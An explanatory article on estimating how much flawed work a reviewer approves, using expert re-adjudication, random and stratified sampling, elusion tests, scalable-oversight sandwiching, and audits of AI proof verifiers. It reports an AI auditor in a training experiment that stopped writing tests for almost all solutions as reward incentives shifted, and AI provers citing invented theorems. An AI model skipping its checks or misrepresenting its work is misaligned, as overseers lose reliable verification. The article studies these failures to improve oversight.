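# Measuring what a reviewer misses with stronger experts and delayed outcomes

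## What a reviewer miss is and why counting it needs a second verdict

A reviewer miss is a flawed piece of work that a reviewer approved. Misses occur in every kind of review, from proofreading to medical screening, and they have become a practical concern for people who use AI systems to write code, draft plans, prove theorems or suggest diagnoses. These users often have a person, a team or another AI model approve or reject each piece of work before it is used. Some flawed work is still approved, and anyone who wants to rely on the approvals needs to estimate how much. The reviewer's own records can't provide that estimate, because the reviewer judged the work sound in both cases and so recorded misses and correct approvals the same way.

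An *item* is one piece of work sent to the reviewer, such as a plan, a code change, a proof or a diagnosis. The *planner* is the AI system that produces the items, and the *reviewer* is whoever approves or rejects them in ordinary operation. The *reference verdict* is the judgement that an evaluator treats as true when scoring the reviewer, and it has to come from somewhere other than the first review. Asking the reviewer to look again is of limited help, because the reviewer usually still lacks the knowledge or time that was missing the first time.

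These definitions treat "flawed" as a yes-or-no judgment. A misleading comment in a program and a command that wipes a database would each count as one flaw, so an evaluator has to decide beforehand how serious a defect must be to count.

### One table, two rates

Suppose that a planner submits 1,000 items and that 100 of them are flawed. The figures are invented and purely illustrative.

| Illustrative figures | Reviewer approved | Reviewer rejected | Total |
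|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed items | 20 (the misses) | 80 | 100 |
| Sound items | 855 | 45 | 900 |
| Total | 875 | 125 | 1,000 |

The reviewer's log contains only the bottom row. A reviewer who rejected 125 items at random would have produced the same bottom row but let through an average of 87 or 88 flawed items instead of 20. Splitting the two columns into flawed and sound items requires a reference verdict.

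With the columns split, an evaluator can compute two rates. The *flawed share of approvals* is the number of misses divided by all approvals, here 20/875, or 2.3%. The *miss rate* is the number of misses divided by all flawed items, here 20/100, or 20%. A team that ships whatever passes review cares about the flawed share of approvals, because it is the chance that an approved item is flawed. Someone deciding whether to keep the reviewer, or let it check a different planner, cares about the miss rate.

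The two can move apart. Let *b* be the share of all items that are flawed, *m* the miss rate, and *r* the share of sound items that the reviewer wrongly rejects. Then

flawed share of approvals = *bm* / (*bm* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *r*)).

In the illustrative case, *b* is 10%, *m* is 20% and *r* is 45/900, or 5%, which again gives a flawed share of approvals of 2.3%. Suppose the same reviewer works with a worse planner that produces 200 flawed items in 1,000. If those flaws are no harder to spot, the reviewer misses 40 of them and approves 760 of the 800 sound items, so the flawed share rises to 40/800, or 5%, with no change in the reviewer. With a better planner that produces only 20 flawed items in 1,000, a reviewer who approved everything unread would have a flawed share of 2%, which is lower than the 2.3% of the reviewer who caught four flaws in five.

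The miss rate is harder to get. Its denominator includes the flawed items that the reviewer rightly rejected, and the log does not separate these from the sound items rejected by mistake. If an evaluator re-examined only the approvals, found all 20 misses, and assumed that all 125 rejections were correct, they would calculate a miss rate of 20/145, or 13.8%, instead of 20%. This error always makes the reviewer look better, because it counts every wrongful rejection as a caught flaw. The evaluator therefore needs a second verdict on at least some of the rejections as well.

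### Where a second verdict can come from

The second verdict can come from a *held-out expert*, a judge with more knowledge, time or tools than the reviewer, who took no part in the first review or in training the planner or the reviewer. The expert *re-adjudicates* items, which means judging them again without regard to the first verdict. The second verdict can also come from a *delayed outcome*, a later event that shows whether an approved item was flawed. For example, a program crashes, a patient whose scan was passed as clear is later found to have a tumour, or someone publishes a counterexample to a proof. Using delayed outcomes requires choosing a *follow-up window*, the time to wait after approval before counting an item as sound. Experts can also judge rejected items, but delayed outcomes can't show that rejecting a plan was a mistake, because a rejected plan never runs.

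Another way to test a reviewer is to plant known flaws among the items. This gives the evaluator an exact count to score against, but only of flaws that somebody thought to plant. Held-out experts and delayed outcomes can reveal other flaws, but nobody knows the true total.

Document review in litigation is a real example of both rates. Each side must hand over the documents relevant to the dispute, so a review team sorts a large collection into relevant and not relevant. Here a relevant document corresponds to a flaw, and setting a document aside as not relevant corresponds to an approval. In June 2026 Robert Keeling and colleagues at the law firm Redgrave LLP published a comparison of two such reviews on about 45,000 documents from a public data set. A 24-person team did one review, using software that learned from the team's choices which documents to show next, and a generative AI tool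 did the other. A subject-matter expert then read a random sample without seeing how the AI tool had rated the documents.

Only 3% of the documents that the human team set aside were relevant, but the team missed 36% of all the relevant documents. For the AI tool, the figures were 1% and 12%. The two rates differ so much because relevant documents were rare. The expert marked only 73 of 1,000 sampled documents as relevant, according to Neil Cameron in *Gen AI TAR*, a critique of the study. The published percentages imply that the human team set aside roughly 880 of those 1,000 documents, including about 26 of the 73 relevant ones.

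The team's routine quality check had put the share of relevant documents found at 100%. Douglas Forrest, an executive at an e-discovery company (e-discovery is searching electronic records for litigation), discusses the discrepancy in ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*. The check sampled only documents that the software had never shown to a person, and it found none that were relevant. The missed documents were ones that a team member had read and wrongly marked as not relevant. The check treated those markings as correct, so in effect it scored the reviewers against their own verdicts.

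This was not an isolated result. The usual calculation also assumes that every document the team marked as relevant really is relevant, which is the same mistake as counting all 125 rejections as caught flaws. *Comparison of Tools and Methods for Technology Assisted Review* (O'Halloran, McManus and colleagues, 2024) compares the usual calculation with one that also samples the documents people had already sorted. ACEDS lists five of the paper's comparisons, and the usual calculation gave the higher figure in all five. The largest gap was 91% against 55%, and in the review that had gone worst the figures were 40% and 24%. In two American cases, one against Uber and one over insulin prices, courts refused to accept a sample of the unread documents on its own.

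### The sandwiching proposal

Researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to do what people want, came to use held-out experts while studying how people can supervise a system that knows more than they do. They call this problem *scalable oversight*, and proposed solutions to it are hard to test. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) describes the difficulty for debate, a scheme in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a human judge. Researchers want to use debate on questions for which no other source of truth exists, but on those questions they cannot check whether the judge sided with the right debater.

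Irving and Askell's solution was to start with questions whose answers the experimenters know and the judge does not. In the experiments they sketched, one debater is told to lie, so the falsehood is planted. They also suggested identifying good judges without planted falsehoods, by comparing a judge's verdicts with those of people who had more time to think, or with known expert judgement.

Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, proposed a more general design in 2021, known as *sandwiching*. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on scalable oversight, credits her with the technique and names Irving and Askell as forerunners. Experimenters pick a task that a model does better than one group of people but worse than another. The less capable group then tries to get the model to produce work as good as the more capable group could get from it. In one of Cotra's examples, people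 who cannot program supervise a model that writes short functions and try to match what software engineers achieve with the same model.

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, described the three parties and ran a first small experiment. The non-experts understand the task and mean well, but lack some of the knowledge needed to do or check it. The model has most of that knowledge but can't be relied on to use it as asked. The experts have the knowledge and judge in good faith. In an example the paper takes from Cotra, people without medical training try to get a language model to give only appropriate medical advice. They may not consult a clinician or the medical literature at any point.

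The non-experts revise their approach until they are satisfied that the model behaves well, which corresponds to a reviewer's approval. The experts then examine the model's behaviour and find out how far that satisfaction was justified. Bowman and colleagues bring the experts in only at the end of each cycle and forbid the non-experts to use even written material that experts produced beforehand. They do this because the experiment is a rehearsal for models that outperform every available expert, when there will be nobody to ask. If clinicians had helped along the way, a good score would show only that clinicians can supervise a model. Bowman and colleagues still include experts in the rehearsal because experts catch mistakes that would otherwise come to light through their consequences in the outside world. The second verdict can therefore come from either a held-out expert or a delayed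 outcome.

The need to measure a reviewer in ordinary use is another reason to keep the expert's verdicts out of training. If the reviewer was trained on the expert's earlier verdicts, the two will tend to agree, including where both are wrong, and an evaluator will mistake that agreement for accuracy. A planner trained on the expert's verdicts may have learned which errors the expert misses.

Sandwiching experiments do not usually count misses. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), users who lack the time or software expertise to check the result direct a model that drafts product requirements, and the measure of success is the gap between what non-expert and expert supervision achieve. To count misses, the evaluator instead goes through the items that the reviewer approved and finds out which of them the expert would have rejected. The roles are otherwise the same: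 the planner is the model in the middle, the reviewer takes the non-expert's role, and the held-out expert gives the final score.

### The assumption that the second judge is better

When two judges give different yes-or-no verdicts on the same item, exactly one of them is wrong, and the disagreement does not show which. Scoring the reviewer against a second verdict therefore assumes that the second is nearer the truth than the first. That assumption needs evidence from outside the comparison. For example, the expert may have had a day where the reviewer had ten minutes, or may have been able to run the code instead of only reading it. Sandwiching justifies this assumption through the choice of task, so Bowman and colleagues treat the experts' evaluation as an upper bound on the quality of supervision.

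A reputation for expertise is a weaker reason to trust a second verdict. Irving and Askell mention political forecasting, where recognised experts may do worse than non-experts. Evidence from later events also calls for some caution, since a crash can have a cause other than the approved change, and a year without incident does not prove the change was sound.

The Redgrave LLP study shows that treating an expert's verdict as the truth can be reasonable when measuring one reviewer and doubtful when measuring another. After his blind reading, the expert went back to 151 documents that he had marked as not relevant and the AI tool had marked as relevant. This time he could see the tool's reasons, and he changed ten of his verdicts. Cameron calculates from this that he had originally missed at least 10 of 83 relevant documents, or about 12%. By the expert's original verdicts, the human team had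 missed 36%, so he still looks like a better judge than the team. The AI tool had missed 12% by the same measure, so the case for treating his verdict as the truth over the tool's is weak.

Cameron adds that no second, more authoritative expert checked the first, so nobody can tell whether the tool's reasons corrected him or only persuaded him. The re-examination also covered only documents on which he and the tool disagreed, so a relevant document that both had missed was never re-examined. A *shared blind spot* is a kind of flaw that both the reviewer and the judge checking it fail to see. Comparing their verdicts leaves such flaws out of the count, however many items are compared.

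## Sampling the approvals for a second look

Held-out experts are usually too slow and too few to judge every approval again, but they can judge a random sample. The flawed share of that sample estimates the flawed share of all approvals. How reliable the estimate is depends mostly on choices the evaluator makes before the experts begin.

### The procedure

The evaluator starts by writing down what counts as a flaw and how severe it must be. An evaluator who waits, and then sees that two borderline items would double the count, has a motive to reclassify them. *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review* (Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, 2026) gives similar advice to litigation teams. It also recommends that they agree beforehand on how much statistical uncertainty they will accept, who will judge the sample and what result will trigger further work. Three of its five authors work for Relativity,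 which sells document-review software.

Next, the evaluator lists every approval in the period under study, because an approval missing from the list cannot be sampled. Approvals that a system granted automatically or that followed an earlier rejection are easy to forget.

The evaluator then uses a random number generator to pick approvals from the list, so that each has the same chance of selection. The evaluator does this after the reviewer has decided, and neither the planner nor the reviewer learns which approvals were picked. A reviewer who knew which plans the experts would see could read those plans more carefully, and the sample would overstate the quality of the rest. Re-judging whichever approvals are convenient, such as those that drew complaints, also distorts the estimate.

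The experts judge the sampled approvals, ideally shuffled with rejections so that they cannot infer the first verdict. The evaluator then computes the rates.

### The estimate and its range

In the illustrative case, suppose that the evaluator draws 200 of the 875 approvals and the experts find 5 of them flawed. The estimated flawed share of approvals is 5/200, or 2.5%, which corresponds to about 22 misses in the whole pile. (The true figures are 2.3% and 20, but the evaluator doesn't know that.)

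The exact 95% interval for this estimate is about 0.8% to 5.7%. A sample of 200 would contain five or more flaws only 2.5% of the time if the true share were at the lower end, and five or fewer only 2.5% of the time if it were at the upper end. If the evaluator repeated the sampling many times, at least 95% of the intervals would include the true share.

The miss rate also requires the number of flawed items among the rejections. There are only 125 rejections, so the experts judge them all and find 80 flawed. The estimated miss rate is therefore 22/(22 + 80), or about 21%. The ends of the interval, about 7 and 50 misses, give miss rates of 8% and 39%.

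The range is this wide because it depends mainly on the five flaws the experts found, and much less on the 200 items they read. Each flaw stands for more than four approvals in the full pile. One more flaw would have raised the estimated miss rate to 25%, and one fewer would have lowered it to 18%. The relative uncertainty shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of flaws found, so halving the range in a large pile takes about four times as many draws.

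These figures treat the pile as endless, but the experts have read 23% of it. The hypergeometric distribution, which describes drawing from a finite pile without putting items back, accounts for this. It narrows the range to between 9 and 46 misses, or a miss rate of 10% to 37%. The narrower range applies only to this batch of 875 approvals. Predictions of how the reviewer will do on future batches should use the wider one.

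When there are too many rejections to judge them all, the evaluator has to sample both the approvals and the rejections. Webber (2012) studied this problem for document searches in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*. *Recall* is the share of relevant documents that a search finds, so it equals one minus the miss rate. In one of Webber's examples, a search retrieves 2,000 documents and leaves 100,000 behind, finding 1,000 of the 4,000 relevant documents. Its miss rate is 75%, but an evaluator who samples 100 documents from each group will estimate only 69% on average. The sample of unretrieved documents contains about three relevant ones on average and sometimes none, which makes the estimated miss rate zero. Small samples therefore tend to underestimate the reviewer's miss rate. In the illustrative case this bias is only about half a percentage point.

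Webber also found that the standard plus-or-minus formula often gives intervals that exclude the true value too frequently. He recommends a simulation that generates many plausible counts of relevant documents for each pile based on the samples, calculates recall for each pair of counts, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

### When the sample contains no flaws

If the experts find nothing wrong in the sample, the simple estimate is that the reviewer missed nothing. In the illustrative case, this would happen about half the time with a random sample of 30 approvals. Webber points out that people who evaluate their own system this way have an incentive to keep the sample small, because a smaller sample is less likely to include a miss.

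An upper limit removes this incentive. Suppose that a share *p* of a large pile of approvals is flawed. Each draw then has a probability of 1 − *p* of being sound, and all *n* draws are sound with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*.

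| Draws, all sound | Upper limit on flawed share, 3/*n* | Exact limit | Flawed approvals this would allow in a pile of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 2.95% | about 3,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 0.99% | about 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.30% | about 300 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.10% | about 100 |

This is a one-sided limit. Software that reports a two-sided 95% interval will put the upper end at about 3.7/*n*.

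The rule is well known in medicine. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons for samples of more than 30 patients. They wanted surgeons to remember it when reading reports of operations without complications, or when a procedure had not yet gone badly wrong in their own practice.

However, the upper limit is a poor substitute for an estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using such limits to be conservative can backfire in later calculations. Suppose one reviewer has a clean sample of 100 approvals and another has a clean sample of 1,000. Their upper limits are 3% and 0.3%. A manager who treated these as error rates would conclude that the first reviewer was ten times worse, even though the samples differ only in size. The paper recommends using what is already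 known about the likely rate and carrying the full range of uncertainty into the decision.

### Drawing more from where flaws are likely

An evaluator often has some idea where the misses are. For instance, plans that change live data may go wrong more often than routine ones. *Stratified sampling* divides the approvals into groups, called strata, and draws a separate random sample from each. The evaluator can then sample more heavily from groups where they suspect more misses, as long as each item's probability of selection, called its *inclusion probability*, is known. In the analysis, the evaluator weights each sampled item by one divided by its inclusion probability, which corrects for the uneven sampling.

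Suppose 125 of the 875 approvals concern live data, and these include 15 of the 20 misses. The evaluator doesn't know which approvals are misses but suspects they are more common in this group, and so draws 100 approvals from this stratum and 100 from the other 750.

| Illustrative figures | Live data | Routine |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals | 125 | 750 |
| Drawn for re-judging | 100 | 100 |
| Inclusion probability | 80% | 13.3% |
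| Weight of each sampled item | 1.25 | 7.5 |
| Flawed items found | 12 | 1 |
| Estimated misses | 15 | 7.5 |

The estimate is 22.5 misses, or 2.6% of all approvals. Without the weights, the evaluator would calculate 13/200, or 6.5%, and estimate 57 misses.

With these figures, the stratified sample of 200 is about as accurate as a simple random sample of 310. The gain depends on guessing correctly where the flaws are. If the guess is wrong, the weighted estimate is still right on average but can be less accurate than one from a simple random sample, because every flaw found in the routine stratum adds 7.5 to the estimated total. Ahmadia and colleagues recommend simple random sampling for most final checks of a document review, partly because stratifying adds complexity.

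Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, used stratified sampling to study oversight of clinical AI. They replayed 300 patient cases stage by stage to AI systems that recommended tests and treatments. At the first serious error in a run, the researchers restarted the system from the same point under different conditions. In one condition they only told it to reconsider, and in another they explained what was wrong and what to do instead. An AI judge scored all 508 of the resulting oversight events, and people with clinical backgrounds rated a sample of 150.

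The researchers drew 50 events from each of three sources of cases. They stratified by AI system and by whether the AI judge had rated the original error as potentially unsafe. They drew at least two events from each stratum, or the only event if there was just one, and allocated the rest in proportion to stratum size. If a stratum held *N* events and the researchers drew *n*, each event in it had an inclusion probability of *n*/*N* and a weight of *N*/*n*.

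After weighting, the explained correction removed the original error in 73.6% of events (95% interval 65.2% to 80.6%), and the bare instruction to reconsider did so in 24.8% (18.0% to 33.1%). The intervals do not overlap, so 150 events were enough to distinguish the two kinds of feedback. The evidence on side effects was less decisive. New and potentially unsafe decisions followed 30.2% of the explained corrections and 19.7% of the bare instructions, and the interval for the difference ran from 1.9 to 19.1 percentage points.

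For a second audit, Chen and colleagues sampled 300 of 1,289 complete runs. They drew more heavily from runs in which the AI judge had found an unsafe or unacceptable decision, but also included runs it had cleared. The cleared runs correspond to a reviewer's approvals, and sampling them allowed the audit to detect harm that the judge had missed. The judge's errors were mostly safe decisions that it flagged as unsafe. It rated 50.0% of all decisions as potentially unsafe, compared with a weighted figure of 23.5% from the clinical ratings.

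### The elusion test

Litigation teams sample their discarded documents in much the same way. In an *elusion test*, someone reads a random sample of the documents the review discarded, looking for relevant ones. The *elusion rate* is the share of discarded documents that are relevant, so it corresponds to the share of approvals that are flawed.

The law firm Sidley describes a 2023 Illinois patent case about a cooling fan worn around the neck, in which the two sides disagreed over whether the plaintiff had handed over all the relevant emails. A special master, an official the court appoints to manage such disputes, helped them agree to an order requiring an elusion test. The sample had to come from both the documents that no search term had matched and those that reviewers had read and judged not relevant. The routine check in the Redgrave LLP study left out the documents that reviewers had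 judged not relevant.

As in that study, a review can have a low elusion rate and a high miss rate. In an example from Ahmadia and colleagues, 100,000 of a million documents are relevant, and a review discards 900,000 with an elusion rate of 5%. The discarded documents therefore include 45,000 relevant ones, a miss rate of 45%.

ACEDS's *There Is No One-Size-Fits-All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR Validation, Part II* works through a more favourable case. (TAR, or technology-assisted review, uses software to help sort documents.) Reviewers find 3 relevant documents in a sample of 1,078 from the discarded pile. The 95% interval for the elusion rate runs from 0.06% to 0.81%, so the review missed somewhere between 60 and 810 documents, a miss rate of 1% to 17%. This range is much narrower than the 8% to 39% in the illustrative case, even though the experts found fewer misses, because this review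 had already found roughly 4,000 relevant documents. Even 810 missed ones would be a modest share of the total. The calculation assumes that the people who read the sample made no mistakes.

Sample sizes in this field often come from a standard formula. It gives about 385 documents for a margin of error of five percentage points, and about 2,400 for two points. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes an "odd fixation" on the figure of 2,399, which became part of a rule for when to stop reviewing. The formula assumes a rate near 50%. At an elusion rate of 2.3%, a sample of 2,399 gives a margin of about 0.6 points, which is still a quarter of the rate.

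The formula is more misleading for recall and the miss rate. Ahmadia and colleagues explain that all 385 documents must then be relevant. If 10% of items are flawed, as in the illustrative case, experts would have to judge about 3,850 items to find 385 flawed ones. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) argues that samples of 385 or even 2,400 documents may expose a major failure but can't guarantee that a review succeeded.

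### Random review of unflagged answers

An evaluator can also sample continuously while an AI system is still in training. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for a pair of models. A *solver* produces answers, as the planner does, and an *auditor* flags those it classifies as wrong, as the reviewer does. A slower and more expensive judge, such as a human or a structured debate, examines every flagged answer, and also examines each unflagged answer with a fixed probability, ρ. The random choice comes after both models have acted, and neither has access to it.

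The proposal uses the same weighting as stratified sampling. Each flagged answer has a weight of 1, and each unflagged answer that reaches the judge has a weight of 1/ρ. With the illustrative figures and a ρ of 20%, the judge would examine all 125 rejections and about 175 approvals. Around 4 of those approvals would be flawed, and each would count as 5 misses. If ρ were 2%, each miss found would count as 50. About two batches in three would then show no misses, and the rest would produce estimates of 50 or more misses. Agarwal and colleagues add that an unflagged answer that never reached the judge has no verdict, so it should not count as correct.

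The main purpose of the random review is to change the two models' incentives. In this setting, an incentive means only that training makes a behaviour more likely. In the paper's basic model, the auditor receives a reward *c* for catching a wrong answer, pays a penalty *f* for a false alarm, and pays a cost *a* for every audit. It can't tell in advance which answers are wrong. Auditing then pays only while the share of correct answers is below

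(*c* − *a*) / (*c* + *f*).

If *c* is 10, *f* is 1 and *a* is 0.1, the threshold is 90%. Once the solver is right more often than that, training favours an auditor that never checks anything, so the solver's remaining errors pass unchecked.

Something similar happened in one of the paper's experiments, in which one small language model (the solver) wrote code and another (the auditor) tried to write a test that would expose a bug. Partway through one training run, the auditor was writing no test for 99.7% of the solutions. About 60% of the solver's outputs on held-out problems were incorrect at the end of that run, so there were still many bugs to find. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the lack of tests to the solver's improvement, which left the auditor with less to gain from checking, but the reward settings may explain more. The auditor lost no points for staying silent about faulty code,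 one for a false alarm, and two for a badly formatted test.

With random review, the auditor can lose reward for letting an error through if the judge later finds it. If the judge reviews 20% of approvals (ρ = 20%) and the auditor loses 5 points for each missed error that the judge finds, it loses an average of 1 point per missed error, assuming that the judge always recognises the error. The solver can now also lose reward for a wrong answer that the auditor approved.

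How strongly this deters the solver still depends on the auditor. Suppose the auditor flags 80% of wrong answers and 5% of correct ones, like the reviewer in the illustrative case, and ρ is 10%. The judge then examines 82% of wrong answers and 14.5% of correct ones. If it condemns 90% of the wrong answers it examines and 5% of the correct ones, a wrong answer is about 73 percentage points more likely to be penalized than a correct one. With an auditor that never flags anything, the gap falls to 8.5 points, and the penalty would have to be nearly nine times larger to deter the solver equally well. Agarwal and colleagues therefore say that random review guarantees some chance of exposure but not deterrence. An auditor that flagged correct answers more often than wrong ones could reverse the incentive.

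No one has tested the proposal directly. In the paper's coding experiments, the researchers could run automated tests on every solution, so they did not need to sample. Using the judge for training also conflicts with using it for measurement, because a judge whose verdicts set the rewards is no longer a held-out expert. Measuring the auditor's misses would require a further random sample, judged by someone whose verdicts never enter the training.

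## Choosing and briefing the stronger experts

A random sample of approvals is useful only if the judges who re-examine it have a definite advantage over the reviewer and instructions that let them use it. Mathematics offers well-documented examples, because AI systems now write proofs of research-level results and only a few specialists can tell whether a given proof works.

### What makes a judge stronger

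Many of these examples come from First Proof, a project that tests AI systems on problems that mathematicians have solved but not yet published. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports on a round from May and June 2026. Four AI systems attempted ten problems, and 30 expert referees judged the resulting 39 solutions.

A judge who works in the item's own specialty can spot errors that look harmless to others. In First Proof, one solution to a problem about randomly driven equations cited a result as holding everywhere when it holds only "almost everywhere", meaning with negligible exceptions. The proof depended on that difference. All three referees recommended rejection, and Abouzaid and colleagues note that a non-expert would have had trouble isolating the error. First Proof found its referees by asking each problem's author who was qualified to judge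 the solutions.

More time lets a judge check the steps that a hurried reader takes on trust. The AI systems tended to spell out routine steps and pass quickly over the hardest ones, sometimes by citing a paper that did not contain the claimed result. For a geometry problem set by Larry Guth of MIT, one system easily deduced the answer from a theorem it attributed to an earlier paper of Guth's. The paper contains no such theorem, and the invented one was essentially the statement to be proved. A referee who did not know the paper would have had to look it up to discover this.

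Tools that run or test the item help experts catch slips in long chains of reasoning. An expert can run a program, or check a proof with a proof assistant such as Lean, which verifies every step of a proof written in its formal language. However, a proof assistant doesn't check whether the formal statement matches the original problem. In October 2026 OpenAI released results on 372 open mathematical problems, and 42% of them came with a complete Lean proof. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer reported in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. By then OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others.

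A judge may also have information that the reviewer lacked, such as a known solution. This guards against a persuasive argument for a false conclusion. In one First Proof problem, the correct answer was yes, but one system tried to prove it was no. A judge who has the right answer can reject such a solution quickly. *PACE* (2026), a paper about an AI system that writes proofs, describes a test in which the evaluators have reference proofs and scoring notes that are withheld from the systems.

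A known solution helps less if the judge only compares conclusions. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) describes using a language model to compare an AI system's results with published answers, and cautions that these comparisons are not reviews of the proofs. Guth's problem was to prove a given statement, so even the solution with the invented theorem would have passed such a comparison. A judge can also go wrong by treating the known solution as the only acceptable one. One system solved the problem about randomly driven equations differently from the human authors, and all three referees rated its proof essentially flawless.

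Using several judges limits the effect of one person's mistake or unusual standards, but the evaluator has to decide beforehand how to settle disagreements. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026), on training AI models for olympiad mathematics, describes a strict rule for a panel of AI judges. Each judge scores a proof separately. If there is a second round, the judges score it again after seeing each other's assessments, and the lowest score counts. This rule catches a flaw that only one judge noticed, but it also lets one mistaken judge reject a sound proof. An evaluator who uses it will tend to count more misses than one who requires a majority.

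OpenAI changed its mind about its proof for problem 2 in First Proof's first round after getting more information and more readers. In that round, held in February 2026, anyone could post solutions and nobody formally graded them. Scientific American reported that experts soon questioned several solutions that had looked credible, and according to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, some were nearly impossible to check. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, cited feedback from experts when he listed the problem 2 proof among six with a high chance of being correct. The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* quotes his statement.

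In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), published six days after the proofs, OpenAI said it now believed this proof was incorrect, citing the official First Proof commentary and further analysis by the mathematical community. The earlier feedback also came from people not fully independent of the work. For some problems, OpenAI had asked the model to expand or clarify its proof after hearing from experts, and an expert whose comments have shaped an item is poorly placed to judge it again.

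### Re-checking an AI verifier on the Erdős problems

Thomas Bloom runs a website that tracks more than 1,100 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In December 2025, Google DeepMind ran Aletheia, an AI research agent, on the 700 problems that the site then listed as open. Aletheia includes a verifier that judges answers written in ordinary mathematical language. The verifier acted as the reviewer and approved 212 answers. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports the results when mathematicians judged those answers again.

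| Human verdict | Answers | Share of the 200 classified |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Technically correct, but did not answer the intended question | 50 | 25% |
| Correct, and answered the intended question | 13 | 6.5% |

The mathematicians marked the other 12 answers as ambiguous, for example because the question was open-ended. The flawed share of approvals was between 65% and 70%, depending on how one counts those 12. Among the 200 classified answers, the share rises to 93.5% if an answer to the wrong question also counts as flawed.

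The verifier could still have been useful despite these figures. DeepMind used it to reduce the answers to a number that a small team could check, and most of the answers it had to judge were probably wrong. Calculating its miss rate would require verdicts on the 488 problems for which it passed nothing. If Aletheia attempted all of those and every answer was flawed, the verifier missed 137 of 625 flawed answers, or 22%. Any sound answers among the 488 would make that rate higher. The illustrative reviewer had a similar miss rate of 20%, but only 2.3% of its approvals were flawed.

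The human review had two stages. The first team worked quickly, and most of its members were not experts in the relevant fields. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made their judgements less reliable. The team narrowed the 212 answers to 27. A smaller group of specialists then examined these 27 carefully and consulted outside experts when an answer was correct but might not be new. The final count of technically correct answers was 63, so at least 36 of them never reached the specialists, presumably because the first team had already seen that they answered the wrong question.

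This arrangement saves the specialists' time, but they never see a sound answer that the first team wrongly discards. Some of the 137 answers counted as flawed could therefore be sound. An evaluator who uses a fast first stage can check for this by giving the specialists a random sample of the discarded answers.

Even careful experts did not always agree. Of the five mathematicians who graded Aletheia's original answer to problem 1051, four considered it correct and one considered it incorrect. They disagreed about one deduction, justified by an appeal to "standard comparison theorems for linear recurrences". The four thought the step was standard enough to leave unproved, and the fifth thought it was not rigorous enough.

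The mathematicians debated the point but didn't agree, so Feng and colleagues used an answer to the same problem from another run of the model and released both versions. That was reasonable for a paper presenting a solution, but an evaluator counting misses can't replace a disputed item with a better one, because they have to decide whether the reviewer should have approved the original. The five mathematicians disagreed about how much a proof may leave out, so they needed a written standard, and adding more specialists might not have settled the matter.

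The slowest part of the work was checking whether the answers already existed in the literature and addressed the intended problem. The number of meaningfully correct answers was substantially higher before these checks, and Feng and colleagues counted as many as nine apparently new solutions that Aletheia had found on its own. The counts fell further after they circulated the answers privately among outside experts, and again after publication, ending at 13 meaningfully correct answers, of which four appeared to be new.

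Feng and colleagues attribute all of these reductions to problems with the literature, not to mathematical errors. The internal panel therefore judged the reasoning well but knew less about earlier work than the wider field did. If an evaluator counts unoriginal work as flawed, the panel needs people who know the literature, and the first published count is likely to be too favourable.

### Blinding, separate reports and fixed verdicts

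A judge who knows that the reviewer approved an item may read it less critically, or may search harder for faults if the stated aim is to find misses. Mixing approved items with rejected ones hides the reviewer's verdict. The human graders in the Erdős study could not be blinded this way, because they read only answers that the verifier had passed.

Blinding judges to the author keeps them from relying on reputation. In First Proof's second round, the editors gave each solution a random animal name, and only they knew which system had written it. The referees still knew that every solution came from an AI system, so the blinding protected against favoritism among the systems but not against a general prejudice for or against AI. To remove that prejudice too, an evaluator could mix in proofs written by people.

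A judge can also have a personal interest in an item. Three solutions to problem 2 closely followed a recent paper by Richard Schwartz, who had set the problem, and two of them did not cite it. One referee, evidently Schwartz, called it shocking that a solution cited older papers but omitted his. He knew the argument well, but he also had a reason to be annoyed. First Proof's rules limited the effect of this on the verdict. Referees had to give correctness the most weight, and could not rate a comprehensible, correct solution below "minor revisions" because of bad citations. All three solutions were rated "minor revisions".

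The editors assigned two or three referees to each solution, depending on how intricate it looked. The referees met at Harvard for two days. They could ask each other to clarify mathematical points but were told to make their own judgements. This rule matters because two reports count as separate evidence only if neither referee has adopted the other's conclusion. Discussion can do little harm once the referees have written their reports, because the evaluator still has a record of what each thought beforehand.

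An editorial board then read the reports and gave each solution one of four verdicts. The published decisions add up as follows.

| Verdict | Meaning | Solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Essentially flawless | Any disagreements are about style | 5 |
| Minor revisions | A few errors that can readily be corrected | 12 |
| Major revisions | A flaw in carrying out the strategy that needs significant work | 3 |
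| Reject | The strategy is not clearly salvageable | 19 |

First Proof counted the top two categories as passes, so 22 of the 39 solutions (56%) failed. If only "essentially flawless" solutions had passed, 34 (87%) would have failed.

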